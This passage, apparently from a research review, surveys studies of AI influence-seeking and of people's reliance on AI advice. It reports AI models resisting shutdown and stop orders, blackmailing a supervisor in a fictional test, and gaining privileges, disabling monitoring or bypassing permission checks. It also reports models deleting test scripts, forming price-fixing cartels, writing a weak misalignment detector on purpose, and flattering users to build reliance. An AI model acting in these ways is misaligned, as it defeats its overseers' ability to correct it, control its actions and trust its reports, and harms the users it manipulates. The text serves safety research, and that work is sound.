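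These results meet Lewontin's conditions only briefly, because inheritance was weak. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% against 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

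Susceptibility also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The tasks were unusual because an honest agent could not pass them.

### Ideas that spread through messages and memory

The cheats in Vaid's experiments contained no instruction to pass them on, but *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that contain one. The paper calls an idea a mind virus if agents that adopt it behave in ways that spread it to others. A mind virus is therefore a greedy pattern in Christiano's sense.

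In one set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers gave one of them a system prompt that promoted an idea, such as love of whales or the supremacy of AI, and let it send messages to the others. To produce these prompts, they selected the ones that had spread best and had a language model rewrite them. They counted an agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file, which can preserve the idea after the agent's context is wiped.

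In one run, agents started a project to protect whales from underwater noise. Harmful ideas spread less well. AI supremacy, for example, spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Ideas also rarely spread far when the infected agent could reach only one other agent directly, and a short warning in the system prompt protected agents almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

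Training data could make inheritance more durable. If a developer trains its next model on the work of deployed agents, an accepted cheat could affect the new model's weights and therefore every copy of it. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misbehaviour. Filtering out the visible cheats might not be enough, because models can pick up traits from text that shows no obvious sign of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite research in which one agent shifted another's dispositions through this effect, called subliminal learning, without either agent detecting it.

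### When selection favours helping people

Selection can also work in people's favour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing AI lineages, each made up of copies that share weights and infrastructure. At any time, a copy either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies. If all lineages benefit equally from a thriving human population, helping people gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals.

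In the model, helpful copies gain their advantage from shared failures. A fault in the common infrastructure can disable most of a lineage at once, and people may choose to restore the copies that helped them. Suppose each selfish copy becomes three in a normal year, while each helpful copy remains one. Every fourth year a failure destroys the whole lineage, and people restore only the helpful copies.

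An entirely selfish lineage triples in each of the three normal years and dies out in the fourth, while an entirely helpful one never grows. A lineage whose copies are each equally likely to act selfishly or helpfully doubles in each normal year and loses half its copies in the fourth, so it ends up four times as large as it began. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness, even though no copy reasons about human welfare.

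This depends on two conditions. People must be able to tell which copies helped them, and the lineage must need people to restore it. In the example, if people restored every copy regardless, or the lineage could repair itself, the entirely selfish lineage would grow fastest. Lo and Zhao show that either condition can erode:

- A growing AI population spreads limited human help over more copies, so each copy has less to gain from it.
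- Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people are tempted to leave the checking to others.

Punishing selfish systems may not solve the problem. If people judge systems imperfectly, very strong penalties can make looking helpful, or escaping control, benefit a system more than being helpful. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, it may not favour enough for people to survive.

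No data support the model, and its main assumption, that helping people slows a lineage's growth, does not fit present AI well. Companies now make more copies of an AI system mainly because customers find it useful. The assumption would be more realistic if AI systems could obtain computing power for themselves.

### Selection inside one developer

Only part of the evolutionary argument depends on competition between companies. Hendrycks's prediction that companies will loosen constraints and stop checking their agents depends largely on rivals doing the same. The agents in the simulated market competed, but a single company would create the same selection by dropping expensive prompts and copying cheap ones. Cheating can spread through one company's team of agents, and one developer could own all of Lo and Zhao's competing lineages. AI that copied itself without supervision would evolve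 even if its developer had no competitors.

Competition can also select for safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Regulation and better engineering also helped. A sole AI developer would need regulators or its own standards to replace that pressure from customers.

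A developer can also select for traits it doesn't want. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when breeders kept their favourite animals without meaning to change the breed. Users' attachment to a model could work in a similar way. Hendrycks suggests that some AI agents may become part of users' personal lives, or take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, which would make them harder to switch off.

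Suppose a company with no rivals offers 100 chatbot characters, ten of which make users feel guilty about leaving. The company wants only to avoid upsetting its customers, so each year it drops the 50 characters that users would miss least and replaces them with one variant of each survivor. If the guilt-inducing characters always survive and their variants inherit the habit, there will be 20 of them after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three.

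Selection among complete models is much weaker, because a developer has only a few of them and considers cost and safety as well as popularity. For example, the protests over GPT-4o only delayed its retirement. A developer could avoid this kind of selection by retiring every model on a fixed schedule, but would then also have to ignore users who preferred an old model because it did their work better.

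## Growing reliance on AI advice

An AI system that can only give advice still affects the world whenever someone acts on that advice. Some researchers have hoped to make powerful AI safe by letting it only answer questions, an approach known as boxing. People can ignore any single answer, but those who find an adviser useful tend to check its advice less, so its influence can grow even if nobody gives it new permissions.

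### A model of growing reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who starts asking an AI assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. The person's goals have not changed, and no single answer did any harm.

In Oberman's model, a person acts as advised with probability e in each round, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round, e changes to

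(1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

where h is how much the adviser's message builds reliance and d is how quickly reliance fades. The factor (1 − e) means that a message has less effect on someone who already follows most of the advice.

Suppose that h is 0.1, d is 0.05 and e starts at zero. After one round, e is 0.1. In the next round, it loses 5% of that and gains 10% of the remaining 0.9, reaching 0.185. By the tenth round, e has passed one half, so the person is more likely than not to do as advised. e eventually settles near two thirds, where each round's gain equals its loss. If the adviser then stops building reliance, e takes about 14 rounds to fall by half.

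### Power as what a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the best result they can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. To calculate this, Oberman models a game in which the person chooses a plan and the adviser chooses the messages that make the result worst.

For example, a person can spend each round on a hard task worth 1 or an easy distraction worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the task. If e is two thirds, they can guarantee an average of only 1/3 per round, because the adviser could recommend the distraction every time. If a kind adviser always recommended the task, the person would still get 1 per round, but the guarantee would remain 1/3 because they could not fully resist if the adviser began recommending the distraction.

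By this strict measure, a patient who nearly always follows a good doctor has lost power. Whether this loss matters depends on how likely the adviser is to change. A chatbot can change overnight for all its users, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

The measure requires no assumption about which goals are likely. Many of the theorems on power-seeking need one, and critics such as Thorstad object that the theorems' conclusions depend mostly on that assumption. Oberman considers each goal separately and proves that, whatever the person wants, a higher e never improves what they can guarantee. However, this doesn't show how many AI systems would try to gain influence, which would take a separate argument about the adviser's reward.

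The proof also requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, a condition Oberman calls "echo". Without it, greater compliance could make the adviser worse off, for example if it wants someone to do A but can only say "do B". With echo, the adviser can always recommend what the person was going to do anyway, so extra influence never makes it worse off. The condition is realistic for chatbots, which can write almost any advice.

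### When building reliance pays

In the model, the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser more will rate the same answer more highly. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or send a flattering message that is slightly less useful but builds reliance. The flattering message lowers approval now but raises it in every later round, which gives the adviser a reason to build reliance.

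In Oberman's numerical example, a flattering message costs 0.1 of approval and has an h of 0.01. Reliance doesn't fade, and approval rises by the same amount as e. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. A flattering message in the first round of a session therefore costs 0.1 and brings later gains worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

where n is the number of rounds before the session ends and reliance returns to zero. With 15 rounds, the gains come to about 0.097, so the best policy is always to give the helpful answer. With 16 rounds they come to about 0.102, and building reliance begins to pay.

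Over sixteen rounds, the adviser gains from only one flattering message, which raises e to just 0.01. If the relationship never ends, the best policy is to flatter for the first 64 rounds, which raises e to about 0.47. An adviser that weighted each round at 99% of the one before would keep flattering until e reached about 0.9.

In an endless relationship, building reliance pays only if the adviser is patient enough. The weight it gives to each next round must exceed

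c / (ah + c(1 − d))

where c is the approval that a flattering message costs and a is how much approval rises with reliance. In the example, this threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91.

An adviser with the same reward can therefore be harmless in short sessions but build reliance in long ones. The model contains no rival advisers, so the incentive to build reliance doesn't depend on competition. A chatbot trained only on ratings of single replies would not have this incentive, unless its developer also selected models by how users behaved later. The assumption that reliance raises approval is plausible, but Oberman offers no data to support it.

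### Which safeguards work

Oberman proves that a pre-release test showing that an adviser has little influence gives no protection over a long relationship. The test measures e at the start, when it may be close to zero, and the adviser's later messages raise it. Checking each message separately doesn't help either, since a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

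In the model, a person's loss consists of the damage done by advice they have already followed and the reduction in what they can guarantee from now on. Oberman subtracts a credit if the adviser is in fact helping.

A cap that keeps e below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversations, limits the reduction in what the person can guarantee. But the limit can be loose. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before and the cap is 5%, Oberman's formula allows a loss of up to half the total value. The adviser may also still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

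Resetting e to zero often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, as in the example with 15 rounds. It doesn't limit how much influence an adviser could gain within a session if it tried.

Neither safeguard restores what the person has already lost. Suppose an adviser keeps recommending an irreversible step, such as selling a family home, and a cap holds e at 5%. The chance that the person still has the home is 0.95 after one round, 0.95 × 0.95 after two, and only about 0.10 after 45, so these safeguards are better introduced at the start.

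A cap and a reset would both be hard to put into practice. A cap would limit good advice as well as bad, and the people enforcing it might rely on AI advice themselves. A reset would delete useful memory from the chatbot without removing the user's habit of trusting it. In the model, a user who still trusts the adviser after a reset starts the next session with a high e.

### What the model leaves out

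People can reason about advice instead of simply following or ignoring it. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman leaves this out of the model, and shows that a person who can reason this way can guarantee at least as much as the model predicts. But this reasoning is another way for advice to affect what people do.

In the model, reliance does not depend on the quality of the advice. Oberman leaves quality out to obtain guarantees that hold however bad the advice is. Real people may stop listening to an adviser that keeps getting things wrong, and they have good reason to rely more on one that is usually right. The equation is therefore a poor predictor of how much people will rely on any particular chatbot.

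The model also treats a person's unaided abilities and goals as fixed. People who lose skills through lack of practice have less to fall back on when they ignore the adviser. They also may not regard the result as a loss if the adviser has changed their goals.

### Advice that follows the user's intent

Much AI safety research aims to build systems that do what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) object that this approach overlooks how people's intentions are shaped by their surroundings, which increasingly include AI. A system that tries to satisfy people's intentions may do better by changing those intentions to make them easier to satisfy.

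Suppose someone choosing between five careers asks an assistant for advice every week. Each time, the assistant recommends the career that best fits the person's current preferences. The person learns more about that career, comes to prefer it, and stops considering the others. The assistant has neither lied nor sought power, and the person is satisfied throughout, but an early preference that was partly due to chance may have decided the outcome.

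Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who learn from experience while a truthful, non-coercive AI recommends actions. Even random early biases could grow and reduce people's agency, or control over their own future. When the AI could affect people's values, those values changed drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The researchers suggest several remedies, including a fixed limit on AI influence over values, similar to Oberman's cap. More generally, they want AI systems to treat preserving human agency as a separate objective.

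Mitelut and colleagues argue that people's intention to keep their agency cannot protect it if an AI system can change that intention. This answers the objection that a system that truly followed people's intentions would preserve their agency, since they already intend to keep it. The argument is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that such systems will tend towards depleting agency by design. A developer could reward a system for serving people's original intentions, though this would have the same problems as rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks.

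They argue that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly judge what preserves human agency. The difficulty with this proposal is that people would then rely on AI to tell them whether they rely on it too much.

### How readily people follow advice

Experiments suggest that many people follow a chatbot's advice even after a single conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a study in which 2,302 people in the UK each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed its advice. More than 60% said they had done so even when the advice was high-stakes.

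Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the figure only from 73.6% to 77.7%. The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with talking about hobbies.

These percentages do not estimate e, because people can do what a chatbot advised without relying on it. Someone who already planned to exercise more, and did so after GPT-4o recommended it, would count as following its advice. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, which suggests that people readily answer yes to this question. Participants also reported their own behaviour, which the researchers did not observe.

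*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) tested whether reliance grows with use. In the study, 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had information from a survey the user had completed, and one had no information about the user. With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot over time, considered it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. The increase in willingness was small, about 0.08 standard deviations per session.

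Reliance grew even with the chatbot that remembered nothing, which is a problem for memory resets as a safeguard. Personal information had less effect than one might expect. In a separate task, people who had used the personalised versions were no more likely than the others to accept impossible suggestions. They were also less willing to take advice after the first session, although the gap narrowed later.

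People who had used the version with memory or the one without personal information also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those who had used the survey version did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so a less natural substitute for a friend, but they did not test this explanation. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how five days without one would have affected them.

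### Reliance in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found examples of strong reliance. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and returned for the next one, over 50 to 100 exchanges. Others asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people who had lost or rejected other support.

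Severe cases are rare. In Anthropic's summary of the study, severe reliance appears in about one conversation in 2,500. A severe risk that the user would hand over value judgements appears in one in 2,100, and a severe risk of actions that conflict with the user's values appears in one in 6,000. But at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 40,000 a day with severe reliance.

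Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Because software accounts for about 40% of use, an average over all conversations understates the risk in those on relationships and lifestyle.

These users asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and it answered instead of helping them decide for themselves. Claude usually did not push them towards reliance. Removing flattery would not be enough, because an honest adviser can also make decisions that the user should make. Anthropic adds that its safeguards mostly examine single exchanges and can miss patterns that develop over time.

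The study has the same limitation. It did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so it cannot show whether anyone's reliance grew. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues cannot explain the rise. Users may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

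People can use AI heavily and still keep control. Anthropic's engineers and researchers report using Claude in 60% of their work, but that figure doesn't show who makes the decisions. Anthropic (2026) describes an independent study in which a Stanford laboratory analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people gave Claude tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of all the conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. Some understood what Claude wrote better than others did, which affects whether they could notice a mistake.

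### Loss of skill

Reliance is harder to reverse if people lose the ability to manage without the adviser. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with fractions in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 12 problems, then lost access without warning and were given three more. They solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for people who had never had help, and they skipped almost twice as many problems.

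Part of this gap may be due to how the researchers excluded participants. They removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but some people with weak skills could pass this check by copying GPT-5's answers. In a second experiment, which tested everyone's skills before GPT-5 was available, the gap was smaller (71% against 77%) and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

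In the second experiment, the results also depended on how people had used GPT-5.

| Reported use of GPT-5 | Participants | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No access (control group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

All four groups had done about equally well beforehand. But participants chose how to use GPT-5, and their pay did not depend on getting problems right, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated. The final test came straight after the help ended, so the experiment gives good evidence that help can lower performance immediately afterwards, but it can't show whether people lose skills permanently.

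Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When they made AI help cheaper to request, people used it more. Those who requested help did worse once it was removed, while those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. Because people chose whether to ask for help, some of this difference may again reflect existing differences between them.

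Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's control over their life. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use GPS lose little by being unable to navigate by the stars. The loss matters more when people need the skill to judge the AI's advice. For example, a programmer who can no longer read code has to trust an assistant's account of what the code does.

Skill loss also weakens the safeguards in Oberman's model. Suppose someone used to succeed at the hard task every time, but after years of following advice succeeds alone only 80% of the time. If e is two thirds, the person can now guarantee about 0.27 per round instead of 0.33. Resetting e to zero would raise this to 0.8, but getting back to 1 would also take practice.

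People may not notice such a loss while help is available. Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how well they would perform alone. A manager who sees only assisted work could make the same mistake, and might not notice until the staff had to check the AI system's work or work without it.

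## What tests of current models show

A test for influence-seeking must give a model the chance to gain influence that its task does not require. Researchers have done this with simulated workplaces, text games and threats of shutdown. They found rates of influence-seeking from almost zero to more than 90%, depending mostly on the set-up.

### Models as system administrators

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in one conversation, such as creating a user account or stopping the program that was using the most processing power. It had up to 25 turns per task, and at every turn it wrote a command and explained its reasoning. Azarm and colleagues looked for five kinds of power-seeking that went beyond what a task needed:

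- self-preservation, such as adding a key of its own so that it could log in again later
- increased autonomy, such as giving itself administrator rights while setting up someone else's account
- resource acquisition, such as taking computing power from other programs
- environment modification, such as switching off security monitoring or starting work that nobody had assigned
- concealment, such as deleting the record of its commands

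Each model did all ten tasks ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 runs across all models. In one condition, the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In another, they included a warning that someone would review its work for shortcuts. The third condition included both the threat and the warning, and the fourth included neither.

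Another language model judged the results and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks (1.8%) for power-seeking. Two people read all 51 and agreed that 40 showed it. They also read a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks, then some more, and found no power-seeking that the judge had missed. Azarm and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge had missed none in any of the 2,749 unflagged tasks.

They used these checks to correct the judge's figures. Let p be the share of tasks that the judge flags, q₁ the share of real power-seeking that it catches, and q₀ the share of harmless tasks that it passes. The corrected rate is

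(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 2,749/2,760, or about 0.996. For all models combined, the formula gives 40/2,800, or 1.4%. For a single model, the formula subtracts about 0.4 percentage points, regardless of how many of the 11 false alarms came from that model.

Six of the models had corrected rates between 0 and about 1.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5.6%. Gemini's figure may be too high, because many of its cases look like confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks, and it often started on them unprompted and made up the details.

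The rates could also be too low. A sample of 51 with no misses is compatible with the judge missing power-seeking in almost 6% of the tasks it passed, or about 160 cases. Reading more tasks lowers that limit, but it is still a strong assumption that the judge missed nothing. In a separate check, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges and to carry on despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. It therefore reliably recognises blatant power-seeking, but this is little evidence of how well it recognises subtle cases.

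The termination threat did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks with neither sentence, 7 with the threat alone, and 15 in each of the other two conditions. These counts are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking either. But the threat did change how some models behaved. When Claude Opus 4.6 was below the 70% threshold, it often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and wrote openly that it was doing so to get above the threshold. The judge scored this as self-preservation, although a conscientious employee given the same warning might do the same.

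The rate was 1.0% for tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20. Gemini's confusion may explain part of this difference, and four of the seven models showed no significant increase with task length.

### Gaming the tests and refusing to stop

Two other kinds of misbehaviour were more common overall. Models sometimes gamed the specification (also called reward hacking), and some resisted a change of goal. During a run, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert ordering the model to abandon its task, with a verification code the model already knew from its instructions. The last two columns of the table give the judge's average scores, from 0 for none to 1 for severe.

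| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Gaming the specification | Resisting a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 had to restore a connection to a website. When the live page did not match the test's expected result, it set up a copy on its own machine and redirected the site's address there. In another task, it struggled for 15 turns and then deleted the test script, which gave it some control over how people measured its work.

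The refusals are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it. It argued that the alert came as a user message when a real one would be a system message, and that someone could have copied the code. The researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. A careful human administrator might also ask for proof, as GPT-5.2 did. Still, it matters that people with legitimate authority tried to stop these models and failed, whatever the reason.

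Training a model to be less suspicious could make it too trusting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

The measured rate of power-seeking also depends on what people think a task requires. Early versions of the judge flagged too much, so Azarm and colleagues rewrote its instructions. The final version did not count unnecessary use of administrator rights if this was standard practice. A stricter definition would have produced higher rates for the same behaviour.

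A low cheating rate does not necessarily come from good motives. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate, but it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its work. It never opened the test files, so it had little opportunity to cheat. A more persistent successor might behave differently.

### Text games and trained agents

An older benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, measured what happens when training rewards success directly. Pan and colleagues introduced it in 2023, using 134 text adventures in which the player chooses an action at each step. GPT-4 labelled more than half a million scenes for features such as deception, harm to others, and the player's physical, economic and social impact. The researchers compared each agent with one that chose at random.

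An agent trained by reinforcement learning earned 35% of the available points and exercised 8% more power than the random agent, which earned 18%. GPT-4, which had no training on the games, earned 27% and exercised 1% less power than the random agent. When instructed to behave ethically, GPT-4 exercised 4% less power than the random agent, but its points fell to 25%.

These results suggest that training on a goal can increase power-seeking, though only modestly. Pan and colleagues chose the 30 test games because points and harm went together in them, so the results overstate how often scoring points conflicts with avoiding harm. Over three-quarters of the available points came from achievements that did not require immoral behaviour. The measure of power counts any large effect on other characters, even a good one, so it can't be compared with the rates in *SysAdmin*, which count only actions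 that go beyond the task.

### Shutdown and replacement

Models have resisted shutdown far more often than they sought power in *SysAdmin*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

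Models resisted shutdown less often when given clearer instructions. When they were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt explained that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, told three leading models that complying meant continuing to run the command. Resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This would have given a model that wanted to survive more reason to resist, so the original result was probably due in large part to a conflict between the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown.

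Thorstad concludes that these results provide little evidence that models would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, because the task was harmless and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. That is a fair reading, but Grok 4's behaviour is still a practical problem. Operators will not always word their instructions perfectly, and Grok 4 continued to resist most of the time even after two clarifications.

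In other experiments, models faced a more direct threat of replacement. In a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 read fictional company emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The emails gave the model both a motive and the means for blackmail, so the result shows what it could do in that situation, but not how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary work.

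Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) attributes blackmail by Claude models to the effects of pretraining, which later training did not suppress enough. If so, the blackmail did not arise in the way theories of fitness-seeking describe, where rewards select for influence.

Steven Adler, a former research leader at OpenAI, tested GPT-4o by asking it to role-play as safety-critical software, such as software for scuba diving. The model could either let safer software replace it or secretly stay in control. According to iAfrica, it stayed in control in up to 72% of the scenarios. The result depended heavily on the framing, and the model sometimes put the user's safety first.

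Models may seek influence more when it helps with their assigned work. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* reports that, in business simulations by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer to control prices. It formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, but both models did it repeatedly. Extra power is of almost no use to an administrator creating a user account but can help a shopkeeper make much more money, so the low rates in *SysAdmin* may not carry over to more open-ended jobs.

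### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

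The model also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment. CyberScoop quotes a longer list from the researchers that includes disrupting monitors and framing colleagues. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in programming work.

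In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat. Two of their evaluations deal directly with influence. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can fabricate a violation to cause this. In the other, it can use blackmail to stop the company from introducing a system that would detect misaligned models. Misbehaviour on the combined evaluations rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to.

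Reward hacking may lead to influence-seeking. Training that rewards a cheat may make a model more willing to frame a colleague for the sake of its own expansion, even if the cheat itself brings the model no influence. However, the experiments are far from ordinary training, because the researchers taught the models how to cheat and gave them tasks that rewarded it.

### Inoculation prompting

In Anthropic's experiment, a training prompt that strictly forbade reward hacking made the model more misaligned. When the prompt allowed reward hacking, the model still learned to cheat but showed much less misaligned behaviour. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and developers use the permissive prompt only during training.

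A likely explanation is that the prompt changes what the model learns from being rewarded for cheating. If the prompt warns against cheating, the model learns to break rules, but if the prompt permits it, the model is following instructions and has no reason to become dishonest elsewhere.

In Jose and Stastny's replication, one such prompt told the model that reward hacking was "considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with these prompts cheated on the tasks but scored about as well on the misalignment evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

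Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model the same idea before the programming tasks, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without the documents or an inoculation prompt. A model's stated views on cheating therefore do not reliably predict how learning to cheat will affect it.

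Inoculation can also hide a problem from standard tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models trained with inoculation could pass ordinary evaluations but misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even prompts with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehaviour. Training a model on its own answers, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the effect but did not remove it. These experiments used training on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic uses inoculation in reward-based training, where the effect may be smaller.

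Mixing in harmless data had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip. An evaluator who didn't know about the recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

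### What developers found in 2026

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in Claude's training as a backup and looks for training tasks that might reward power-seeking. For the *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026, it had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview rate every reinforcement learning environment on whether power would help a model score well in it. No environment received a rating above 18 out of 100. Staff read all those rated above 5 and found nothing worrying.

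This result is reassuring about one cause of influence-seeking, but the auditor was a version of the model that Anthropic was training. Anthropic also had no precise definition for it to apply, and the check can't detect tendencies that come from pretraining. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes gained extra access to the computer it was running on when something blocked its work. Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, but thought it posed more risk than earlier models because it was more capable and worked with less supervision.

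In September 2026, Anthropic reported on its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the individual responses monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal or a long-term effort to escape oversight.

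A model that bypasses a permission check to finish its work has gained influence that nobody gave it. Such incidents fit the definition of influence-seeking as a means to another aim, though they are nothing like a plan to take control. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave.

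OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra uses tools. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning shows and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. It regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

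### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its alignment results. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* discusses a comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about being tested in almost every run. Any good behaviour in those runs doesn't show what the model would do if it thought the situation was real.

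A model that recognises a scenario as contrived could also behave worse than it would in a real one. An email about an affair, just before a planned shutdown, resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model that takes it for fiction might continue the story. Contrived scenarios can therefore understate or overstate how badly a model would behave, and a high rate of blackmail in them doesn't prove that the model would blackmail a real person.

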